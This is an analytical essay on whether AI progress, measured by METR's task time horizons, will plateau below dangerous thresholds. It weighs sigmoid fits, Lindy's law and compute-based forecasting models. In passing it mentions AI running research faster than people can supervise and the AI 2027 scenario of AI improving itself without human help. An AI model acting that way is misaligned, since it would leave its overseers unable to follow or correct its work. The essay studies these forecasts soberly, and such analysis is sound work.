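# Will AI progress stall before it becomes dangerous? How to assess the arguments

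## What a claim that AI will stall has to say

The length and difficulty of the tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can complete have grown quickly and fairly steadily since about 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours. If this growth continues, AI systems may become able to do things that are dangerous in themselves or in the wrong hands, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or running AI research faster than people can supervise it. A common reply is that progress will level off before AI gets that far. This is a plateau claim, meaning a claim that a named capability will level off below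 a named threshold. Such claims matter for policy because a government that expects a plateau has little reason to prepare for capabilities above it.

Most people hear the claim as the slogan that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. (A quantity grows exponentially when it keeps doubling at regular intervals.) The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI must eventually run into some constraint, as multiplying bacteria do. That much is right, and even Scott Alexander, who attacks the slogan in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that it is technically true.

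The claim that AI progress will follow an S-curve doesn't tell us when the curve will flatten or how high it will be by then. An S-curve could flatten next month or at a thousand times today's level. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* concedes that the question that matters is when the flattening comes.

### Four blanks to fill in

For evidence to count against a plateau claim, the person who makes it has to supply:

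- a measure of ability, including the kind of task and the success rate;
- a threshold on that measure, above which the danger lies;
- a ceiling below the threshold, which the curve will never exceed;
- a cause for the levelling off, or a date by which it will show.

A claim that AI will stall at some level of capability needs to include a cause, such as "the training data will run out", or a date, so that people can check it before any system exceeds that level. Without either, the claim can be proven wrong only when a system does exceed it, which is late to find out.

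The threshold must also be one that AI has not yet crossed. Anthropic has set one such threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her judgment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold already. If she is right, a plateau now would come too late to keep AI below it.

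People who expect the trend to carry AI past a threshold also need to specify the measure, the threshold, the date by which they expect AI to pass it, and why the trend should last that long.

### The usual measure: time horizon

Most of these arguments use METR's time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They have skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time them. Then they give the same tasks to an AI system, with several attempts at each, and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time that people needed. In the form that METR uses, slightly rearranged, the curve is

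p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The remaining letter, h, is the 50% time horizon: put t equal to h and the formula gives one half. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours should therefore succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. This says nothing about how long the system can work unattended. AI systems typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

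The figure depends heavily on the success rate required and the kind of task, which loose talk of "AI progress" leaves out. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar, and that the 80% version of the graph has the same general shape but is much lower. The kind of task can matter even more. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where the system works from what is on a screen. At that ratio, a system with a 16-hour horizon in software would manage only 10 to 24 minutes of visual computer use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's latest results still show exponential growth in some abilities, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. Someone could therefore consistently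 expect progress to plateau in judgment but not in coding.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying AI is "hitting the wall" requires a scale on which each added unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. He thinks no measure of AI ability is such a scale. If he is right, a flat stretch on a chart might result from the scale used, and the most anyone can defend is the claim that AI has plateaued on a stated measure.

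### Sigmoids, ceilings and inflection points

The technical name for an S-curve is a sigmoid: a curve that starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. Alexander gives the total number of cases in an epidemic as an example. Each patient infects others and the count multiplies, until most people have caught the disease and only a few holdouts remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

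h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t is now the calendar date, C is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, at which the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten. Before that date each month adds more than the month before, and afterwards each month adds less. Around the inflection itself, as *Large language models are not improving exponentially* notes, growth is close to a straight line.

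At the inflection point the formula gives C/2. A logistic curve at that point has exactly one doubling left, so anyone who says that such a curve has passed its inflection has also named a ceiling, perhaps without noticing. (Other sigmoids put the inflection elsewhere. On the Gompertz curve it comes at about 37% of the ceiling, with 1.4 doublings to go.)

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's data and dates the inflection to 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August, had one of about 137. The curve was therefore near two hours at its inflection, and since a logistic curve levels off at twice that value, the implied ceiling is near four hours. A single new model with a horizon well above four hours could refute that claim. Ge, Bastani and Bastani,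 however, write that it is not clear that progress will plateau, and that new breakthroughs could keep it going.

Estimating a ceiling from the early part of a curve is very hard. A logistic curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it resembled at the start. At half its ceiling, which is its inflection point, it is 50% below, a factor of two. But the error range that METR reports for a single model is often a factor of two in each direction. One model's result is therefore barely enough to distinguish a curve at its inflection point from one that is still exponential. Results from several models narrow this down, but METR warns that with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can yield wildly different ceilings. An argument for any particular ceiling therefore has to rest largely on what would cause it.

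### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that AI progress will stall may mean that growth will slow, pause, or end for good, or only that AI will not reach the threshold by a certain year. AI will stay below the threshold permanently only if growth ends for good before AI reaches it.

The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown and gives a cause and a date. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. The post predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. It does not predict a ceiling, and its author's median estimate is that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, is three years away.

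While growth is paused, the pause looks the same as a permanent end. Airspeed records, another of Alexander's examples, climbed in stages as engineers switched to jets once propellers had reached their limits. The present record, about 3,500 km/h, still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for a better technology. People could not have told from the curve alone which plateau would last. Anyone who predicts an end to growth therefore has to explain why no successor to the present methods will arrive, or why nobody will fund it.

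People who expect no plateau routinely predict that AI won't reach some level in a given year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance to anything above about 40. She therefore gave at least a four-in-five chance that no system would reach, say, 160 hours in 2026. Yet she was predicting fast growth, and by early March, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she already thought her numbers were much too conservative.

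Doubting that AI progress will continue is different from claiming that it will stall. When Marcus writes that "we don't know that the curves will keep going", he is declining to forecast. That is reasonable, but it supports a plateau no more than it supports an acceleration.

### How many doublings are left

Suppose that the best AI system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and that the threshold is a working month, about 167 hours. (The month is a stand-in. METR's researchers used it in their own forecast of 2025, and companies define their danger thresholds quite differently.) The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 10.4, which is about 3.4 doublings. How long that takes, and whether it happens at all, depends on the pace:

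| Pace of growth | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling every four months | 13.5 months | none |
| One doubling every seven months | about 2 years | none |
| One doubling a year | 3.4 years | none |
| Three doublings in the first year, then half as many each year | about 15 months | 1,024 hours |
| One doubling in the first year, then half as many each year | never | 64 hours |

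*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports an average doubling time of seven months since 2019. Newsroom America reports that the recent doubling time on METR's original plot is four months.

If growth starts at three doublings a year and that rate halves every year, the slowdown is severe and growth does come to an end. The yearly figures (3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on) add up to six doublings, a factor of 64. The slogan is true of this curve, yet AI still crosses the working-month threshold, only six or seven weeks later than it would have with no slowdown.

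Anyone who claims that AI will reach a true plateau must therefore believe that fewer than 3.4 doublings remain in total, over all future years. This is a strong claim, because if there are three doublings in the first year, the pace would have to fall by nearly nine-tenths every year to keep the total that low. The claim is easier to defend for someone who thinks the pace has already dropped to one doubling a year and will halve every year, but then the drop should be visible in the data.

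The example only illustrates the argument and is not a forecast, because 16 hours is about the longest time horizon METR could measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Only 31 of those 228 tasks take eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 (METR, 2026). Lee points out that even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. If the starting point is off by a factor of two, the distance to a working month changes by one doubling, so it could well be 2.4 doublings or 4.4. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the update, still describes capabilities as getting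 harder to measure.

Some doublings in task length are harder for AI than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises by nearly the same amount with each doubling. This gives the arithmetic above some support, but the longest tasks in his data are much shorter than a working month.

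People in this dispute disagree about how to tell how many doublings are left. Alexander and others think we should expect a trend to continue until somebody shows why it should stop. Some forecasters put little trust in a bare trend, whichever way it points, and want a model of the computing power, data and research that drive it. Ge and colleagues suspect that the data may already show a slowdown. Other researchers expect present methods to hit a ceiling whatever the budget, and some accept the rising scores but doubt that the danger is as near as the scores suggest.

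## The view that a trend continues unless someone shows why it should stop

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) that people wrongly assume AI progress will flatten soon just because it must flatten at some point. He lists forecasters who made that mistake about birth rates, solar power and AI itself.

The best way to tell how long a trend will last, he writes, is to understand what produces it. Forecasters can predict the course of an epidemic if they know how fast the disease spreads, how readily patients recover and how many people can still catch it. AI forecasters understand only some of what produces AI progress. They know how data centres work and what they cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data. And nobody really knows why AI systems improve so regularly as developers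 train larger models with more data and computing power, or whether that regularity will last.

Alexander recommends Lindy's law to someone who understands nothing about a process, which is to expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He then poses a dilemma for anyone who claims that AI will never reach some frightening level.

If people who expect AI progress to stall have a model of what drives it, they should show that model. It should estimate how fast data centres and algorithms will improve, and they should be able to say where existing models, such as the AI Futures timelines model, went wrong. If they instead treat AI as a black box, they should explain why they don't start from Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Most people date the era of scaling from 2019, so it was seven years old when Alexander wrote.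 The law then suggests about seven more years, and he puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

Seven more years of the trend would be more than enough for AI to reach the working-month threshold, which would take about two years even at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months. If Alexander's default is right, a plateau below that threshold is unlikely, and anyone who predicts one needs evidence.

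### Where the rule comes from

The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named Lindy's law in 1982 after a story about comedians' careers and Lindy's Deli, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). The best-known argument for the law is in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), by the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott took the Copernican principle, that we should not assume we occupy a special place, and applied it to time.

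In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) describes how he had the idea on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. His visit wasn't timed to see the wall go up or come down, so he assumed he was seeing it at a random point in its life. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. The wall's remaining life would be three times its age at the start of that middle half and a third of its age at the end. Gott told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

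The general rule takes only a few steps. Call the age of a process T and its total life L. If we observe it at a random moment, the fraction T/L is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The process lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which means that T/L is at most T/(T + t). For a fraction that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it lies below some value is simply that value. So

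P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

If a trend has lasted for time T, the chance that it lasts a further time t is T/(T + t). When t equals T, the chance is one half, which is Lindy's law. With T = 7 and t = 2, the chance is 7/9, or 78%. The remaining 22% is the chance that the trend ends sooner, and this is Alexander's figure.

Alexander illustrates the rule with a geyser. Suppose all you know about geysers is what you read on a sign, which is that this one last erupted 100,000 years ago. For it to erupt in the next hour, you would have to have arrived during the last hour of a cycle lasting more than 100,000 years. The formula puts the chance of that at about one in 900 million. If the last eruption had been ten minutes ago, the chance would be 86%.

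### How little the rule excludes

Gott usually gives a 95% interval for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old trend, the interval runs from about nine weeks to 273 years, which covers almost any forecast about AI.

The upper end is impossible. A time horizon that doubled every seven months for 273 years would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁴¹, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The middle of the distribution is more useful. The rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 78% chance of lasting two more years, 58% for five and 41% for ten. These odds weigh against a confident prediction of an imminent plateau, but they don't justify confidence that the trend will run into the late 2030s.

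Gott regards the rule as well tested. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports that 40 had since closed, all within his 95% limits. He also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, and the formula had held in 295 of the 312 settled cases.

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves points out that Gott's interval for the musical *Cats* ran from 100 days to 415 years, and that anyone can succeed with intervals that wide. He thinks the fair test is whether Gott would bet on the long futures that his rule gives substantial odds.

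### When did the trend begin?

The formula needs an age, and people can reasonably disagree about when AI's present trend started. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a later essay on Alexander's blog, lists the discoveries that led to today's language models, and several of them would do as a starting point. The age makes a large difference to the forecast:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
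|---|---|---|
| 1967: neural networks with several layers | 59 years | 3% |
| 2012: deep learning wins a major image-recognition contest | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2017: the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019: the usual date for the era of scaling | 7 years | 22% |
| Late 2022: ChatGPT | 3.5 years | 36% |
| September 2024: the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1 | 1.7 years | 55% |

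(A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.)

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* counts the question of how to define the thing among the "shallow criticisms" of the law, since anyone who wants a precise prediction can settle on a definition. That is fair for a book or a building, but for AI the answer depends mostly on the definition, which moves it from 3% to 55%.

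Alexander writes that the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since it last changed, which suggests dating a trend from its last change. Time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, so on that reading the present trend was about two years old when he wrote and had an even chance of changing again within another two years.

But the next change of shape could be another speed-up or a mild slowdown rather than a plateau. A plateau would end growth altogether, so the relevant age is that of the whole run of improvement in AI, which goes back to at least 2012. A forecast that AI will reach a threshold by a certain month at the present pace relies on a much younger trend. Lindy's law therefore counts against plateau claims more than Alexander's 22% suggests, and it also weakens forecasts that extend the latest doubling time for years ahead.

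### Does the rule survive what we know?

Caves found two mistakes in Gott's derivation. One is that Gott goes straight from the age of a process to a forecast. Probability theory requires you to start from the expectations you had about how long such processes last before you learned the age, and then update them.

The other mistake is to overlook a piece of evidence. A random moment in history will probably fall before a given process begins or after it ends, so finding the process under way is evidence that it is long-lived. Caves shows that this evidence exactly cancels Gott's reason for favouring shorter lives. The process's current age therefore only rules out lifespans shorter than that age, and the relative probabilities of the longer ones stay the same.

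Gott's formula can still be right, but only for someone whose earlier expectations had a particular form. Caves shows that this form means the person can identify no time scale for the process, past or future. In one of his counterexamples, you knock at the wrong door and find a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's formula gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Nobody believes this, because everybody knows roughly how long people live.

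Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined (Guinnessy 2000, abstract). He later replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that his 95% formula would do well across all 24.

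Ord's paper explains how both men can have a point. Suppose you guess, in every year of every dog's life, that it will live as long again as it already has. Half your guesses will be too low and half too high, whatever the true pattern of dogs' lives. The guesses are well calibrated in that sense, but they are still poor, because they are much too low for puppies and much too high for old dogs. Knowing that the errors balance out across all dogs is little help to someone forecasting how long one old dog will live.

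Gott doesn't claim that his rule beats better information. When his paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more. Gott then took into account the constitutional limits on a president's term and the records of earlier presidents, which narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared. Gott says he uses the rule when a time scale may exist but he doesn't know what it is.

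AI falls somewhere between the unknown geyser and the elderly dog. We know at least one time scale, because spending on AI can't grow much faster than the economy for many decades. The effect on the forecast depends on how near the limit is. If all you know is that the trend must end within 50 years, ruling out longer futures and rescaling the remaining probabilities raises the chance of an end within two years only from 22% to 25%. If you know it must end within ten years, the chance rises to 38%. Caves's criticism therefore rules out the long end of Gott's forecast but changes Alexander's two-year figure much less, unless someone can show that a limit is close.

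### Other shapes, and trends that age

Alexander adds a doubt of his own to the 22%. It assumes a Pareto distribution, and he admits that he doesn't know what that would mean for AI. In a Pareto distribution the chance of lasting t more years is

(T / (T + t))^α

where α sets how quickly long lives become rare. Gott's rule is the case α = 1. Ord shows that this is what follows if the median remaining life always equals the present age. If the mean remaining life equals the age instead, α has to be 2. The two versions of the law are incompatible, since with α = 1 the mean is infinite.

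Alexander states the law both as what happens "on average" and as a median. For a seven-year-old trend, the average version (α = 2) gives a 40% chance of ending within two years, and the median version (α = 1) gives 22%. Ord also discusses a mechanism proposed by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which the health of a process drifts up and down at random until it hits a floor. That gives α = ½ and a 12% chance. The estimates from these three respectable versions of Lindy's law therefore differ by a factor of more than three, even with the start date fixed.

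Ord shows that something like the law holds under ordinary assumptions. Suppose that a trend has the same chance of ending every year, called its hazard rate, but you have no idea what that chance is. Each year the trend survives is evidence against the higher rates, so your estimate of its remaining life grows, even though its actual chance of ending hasn't changed.

Pierre-Simon Laplace found a similar result for an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If each good year for AI counts as a white ball, the chance of a bad year after seven good ones is 1/9. Gott's formula gives 1/8.

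A harder objection is that some trends become more likely to end as they get older. AI progress might be one of them, because it uses up money, electricity and data. Ord's mathematics covers part of this case. If the hazard rises in proportion to the trend's age, but you don't know how steeply, Lindy's law still holds in a weaker form, with α = 2 again. The median remaining life of the seven-year-old trend is then 2.9 years.

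The law fails altogether if the hazard rises exponentially, as the risk of death does for humans in later life. AI may be close to that case, because its use of resources has been growing exponentially. When the use of a fixed stock doubles every year, half the stock is still there one year before it runs out, so the age of such a trend is very weak evidence of how long it has left.

Alexander would reply that the stock of training data isn't fixed, since researchers have repeatedly found new ways to produce data when the old sources looked exhausted. But he also asks how long they can keep doing this. Modeling what drives AI progress is at least an attempt to answer that question, which the age of the trend can't settle.

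### Do people ask at a random moment?

Gott's derivation assumes that nothing about the process made you look at it when you did. He warns readers not to use his rule at a friend's wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests have come to see it begin.

People may likewise be arguing about AI now because its progress is so striking. If large gains draw attention, the arrival of many new observers is a mild sign that the curve is near its inflection point, and Lindy's law will lead them to expect the trend to last too long. Alexander's essay has a version of this problem, because he wrote it soon after a new model had far exceeded a curve published by a Wharton team, which is when extrapolation looks most convincing.

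One remedy is to make the forecast on a fixed schedule instead of when the news is exciting. Suppose someone had applied the rule every January from 2020, with 2019 as the start of the trend. The first three median forecasts would have had the trend ending by 2021, 2023 and 2025, all of which were too early. The rule's median forecast is too early whenever a trend is in the first half of its life, and too late whenever it is in the second half. A fixed schedule removes the bias from choosing a dramatic moment, but it doesn't reveal which half the trend is in.

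### A limit without a full model

A person may know one hard limit and very little else. Alexander's dilemma leaves out this middle case because it allows only for a complete model or a black box.

In the standard example, Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, largely because engineers kept making transistors smaller. We can tell without a model of the chip industry that this shrinking must stop, because an ordinary silicon transistor needs parts at least a few atoms across. A part 20 nanometres wide spans fewer than a hundred silicon atoms, so its width can halve at most about six times. That limit is a good reason to predict an end to shrinking, whatever Lindy's law implies.

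Someone who argues that growth will stop needs to show only one binding constraint, while someone who argues that it will continue has to believe that no constraint will bind. Alexander therefore asks for too much when he expects every sceptic to have estimated data-centre growth and algorithmic progress. He nearly concedes this in his airspeed example, where he grants that a smart engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet.

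But the limit has to apply to AI progress as a whole. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that AI will level off at about our own level of knowledge, give or take a factor of ten, and its first reason is that Moore's law is reaching its limits. Transistor size does have a limit, but a company that can't get smaller transistors can still buy more chips, use them more efficiently or improve its algorithms. The essay also declines to guess when computers will match the processing power of the human brain, so it doesn't clearly connect the hardware limit to the level at which it expects AI to stall.

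Someone who argues that a limit will make AI progress plateau has to show that the capability depends on the limited quantity, that nothing can substitute for it, and that it will run out before AI reaches the threshold. This doesn't require a full model of AI progress, but it does require much more than pointing out that a physical limit exists, such as the size of atoms.

### Who has to prove what

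Alexander puts the burden of proof on whoever says AI will never reach a given level. Others put it on those who extrapolate trends. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects that "you can't just take any trend and extrapolate it indefinitely". *Forecasting transformative AI* asks how good a forecasting method has to be before we should take its predictions of world-changing AI seriously, which also puts some of the burden on the forecaster.

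Lindy's law has faults, but it suggests a fairer way to divide the burden of proof. It gives a probability that the trend will last until any given date, and anyone more confident than that, in either direction, needs evidence to justify the difference. If the trend began in 2019, the odds are 7 to 2 that it lasts two more years. Someone who is 90% sure that it will end by then needs evidence that is about 30 times more likely if they are right than if they are wrong. Someone who is 95% sure that it will last the two years needs evidence that is only about five times more likely if they are right. Over ten years, the starting odds are 10 to 7 against the trend lasting, and someone who is 90% sure that it will last needs evidence that is about 13 times more likely if they are right.

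So a claim needs stronger evidence the more confident it is and the further it is from the default, and either side can end up needing strong evidence. The start date also matters. If the trend began in September 2024, someone who is 90% sure it will end within two years needs a ratio of only about 7.5 instead of 30. Each side should therefore say which trend it means and when that trend began before it accuses the other of having no evidence.

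Someone who merely doubts that the curves will continue, as Marcus does, makes no confident claim and needs little justification. Ord is similarly uncertain in *Broad Timelines* about when AI will transform the world. He thinks there isn't enough evidence to settle on a date, and his summary of the essay recommends a very broad spread of probabilities over early and late dates. That spread leaves a real chance that AI will transform the world soon, so it isn't a claim that progress will plateau.

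### What is likely and what is worth preparing for

People who say that exponentials become sigmoids often mean that there is no need to worry. That conclusion about what to do doesn't follow from a forecast alone.

adgeo, in *adgeo's shortform*, describes showing METR's curve to statistically literate friends, who answer that past performance is no guarantee of future returns. An investor who hears that warning keeps their money out of a risky fund. With AI, the same uncertainty can point the other way, because the cost of wrongly expecting a plateau may be far greater than the cost of wrongly expecting growth. adgeo concludes that the burden of proof can reverse depending on the claim, even when the data are the same.

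Deciding whether to prepare is like deciding whether to buy insurance. Let p be the chance that AI passes the threshold, D the harm that preparation would prevent if it does, and C the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile when p × D is greater than C. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will plateau before the threshold has p = 20%, and should still prepare if the harm prevented is more than five times the cost. To argue against preparing, they would have to show that p is tiny, that the harm is modest, or that the preparations would be expensive or useless.

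The severity of the possible harm doesn't make continued AI progress any more likely, so it can't support a forecast that progress will continue. Nor is the S-curve an argument against safeguards. A government can think a plateau more likely than not and still have good reason to pay for the safety tests it would need if the plateau doesn't come.

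## The view that a forecast must model what drives progress

Some forecasters think the age of a trend is too weak a guide to how many doublings are left. They prefer an input model, which predicts capability from computing power, data, algorithms and research effort. Alexander demands such a model from people who expect a plateau, but those who expect continued growth need one just as much.

### From chips to a date

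An input model works in four steps:

1. Project how much physical computing power, or compute, a leading company will use to train its AI systems.
2. Multiply that by the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Forecasters call the product effective compute.
3. Convert effective compute into a score on some measure of ability, such as the time horizon.
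4. Read off the date on which the score crosses the threshold.

Suppose that compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so that effective compute grows 15x. Suppose also that this is what doubles the 50% time horizon every four months, which is eightfold a year. (These rates are assumptions for the sake of the example.) The simplest conversion between the two is a power law,

h ∝ (C × A)^γ

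where h is the horizon, C is compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and γ is log 8 / log 15, or about 0.77. The 3.4 doublings from a 16-hour horizon to a working month therefore require about 21 times today's effective compute.

Compute growth could fall to 1.5x a year, for example if investors stop paying for ever larger data centres. If researchers keep improving algorithms at 3x a year, effective compute still grows 4.5x a year. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, to about 1.3x a year, effective compute only doubles each year.

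| | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Horizon doubles every | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 5x a year | 3x a year | 15x a year | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms hold | 1.5x | 3x | 4.5x | 7 months | 24 months |
| Both slow | 1.5x | 1.3x | 2x | 16 months | 54 months |

The same fall in compute growth delays the working-month horizon by less than a year in one case and by more than three years in the other. The difference comes from how much research relies on experiments, and neither case includes a ceiling on progress.

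To get a ceiling below the threshold, you also have to assume either that effective compute never grows another 21-fold or that the power law breaks down. The first would require compute to level off and researchers to run out of large improvements to algorithms. In the second case, more effective compute would no longer make horizons much longer. A slump in data-centre construction doesn't establish either assumption.

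### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the pessimistic assumption, that algorithmic progress slows along with compute, and apply it to real data. They take their account of algorithmic progress from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times that rate. Under the paper's further assumption that companies expand training and experiments together, effective compute speeds up and slows down with compute.

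Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Within this model, that can only happen if the horizon is a power law in effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizons.

The paper tests the power law on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, horizons rose with compute in a nearly straight line, at a similar slope in both families, though the line flattened slightly at the top. The paper doesn't treat evidence from two families as decisive.

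The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. On that path, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so it is further from one month when the slowdown begins. For the same reason, a compute slowdown delays distant thresholds much more than near ones.

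If the line really is flattening at the top, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that compute for experiments is what limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out AI systems improving their own software faster and faster without extra chips. When they added human researchers to the equation, they found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But OpenAI's staff was growing 1.6x a year, and AI systems that can do research might expand the effective workforce far faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which is about where they are now.

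The paper also estimates γ at about 0.45, well below the 0.77 in the example. With effective compute growing 15x a year, this implies that time horizons double every seven months, which matches the average since 2019 but not the faster pace of recent years. If the lower figure is right, something besides growth in effective compute has been speeding up the growth of horizons, and AI would need about 170 times today's effective compute to reach a horizon of a working month. A plateau below a working month would then be more plausible.

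Even so, the research equation doesn't easily produce a plateau. If a company's compute stopped growing, the company could still run the same number of experiments every year, so its algorithms would keep improving, ever more slowly but without limit. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts β between 0.3 and 1. With those values and the other numbers from the worked example, algorithms alone would take between 4½ and 18 years to supply the missing factor of 21. A true plateau would require adding a limit on how efficient algorithms can get to the equation.

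### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. Its forecasting model, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes, has three stages:

- AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.
- AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes human researchers obsolete.
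- AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

All three share the same loop. Human staff, AI labour and compute for experiments improve the software. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and as it grows, AI can do more of the research. Progress can therefore speed up even while compute growth slows, which can't happen in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

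The most important parameters include how much effective compute an automated coder needs, how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters write that only some of these values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They don't model training data separately but assume that it keeps pace with algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, lengthens his personal timeline partly because it might not.

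The original version set the requirement for an automated coder by extending METR's time-horizon trend, and the AI Futures Project cites Lindy's law as a reason to trust that trend for at least a few more years. So this input model still relies on a black-box forecast that horizons will keep rising, but it ties the rise to effective compute, while a simpler forecast ties it to calendar time.

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Horizons had grown faster than both forecasters expected. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one.

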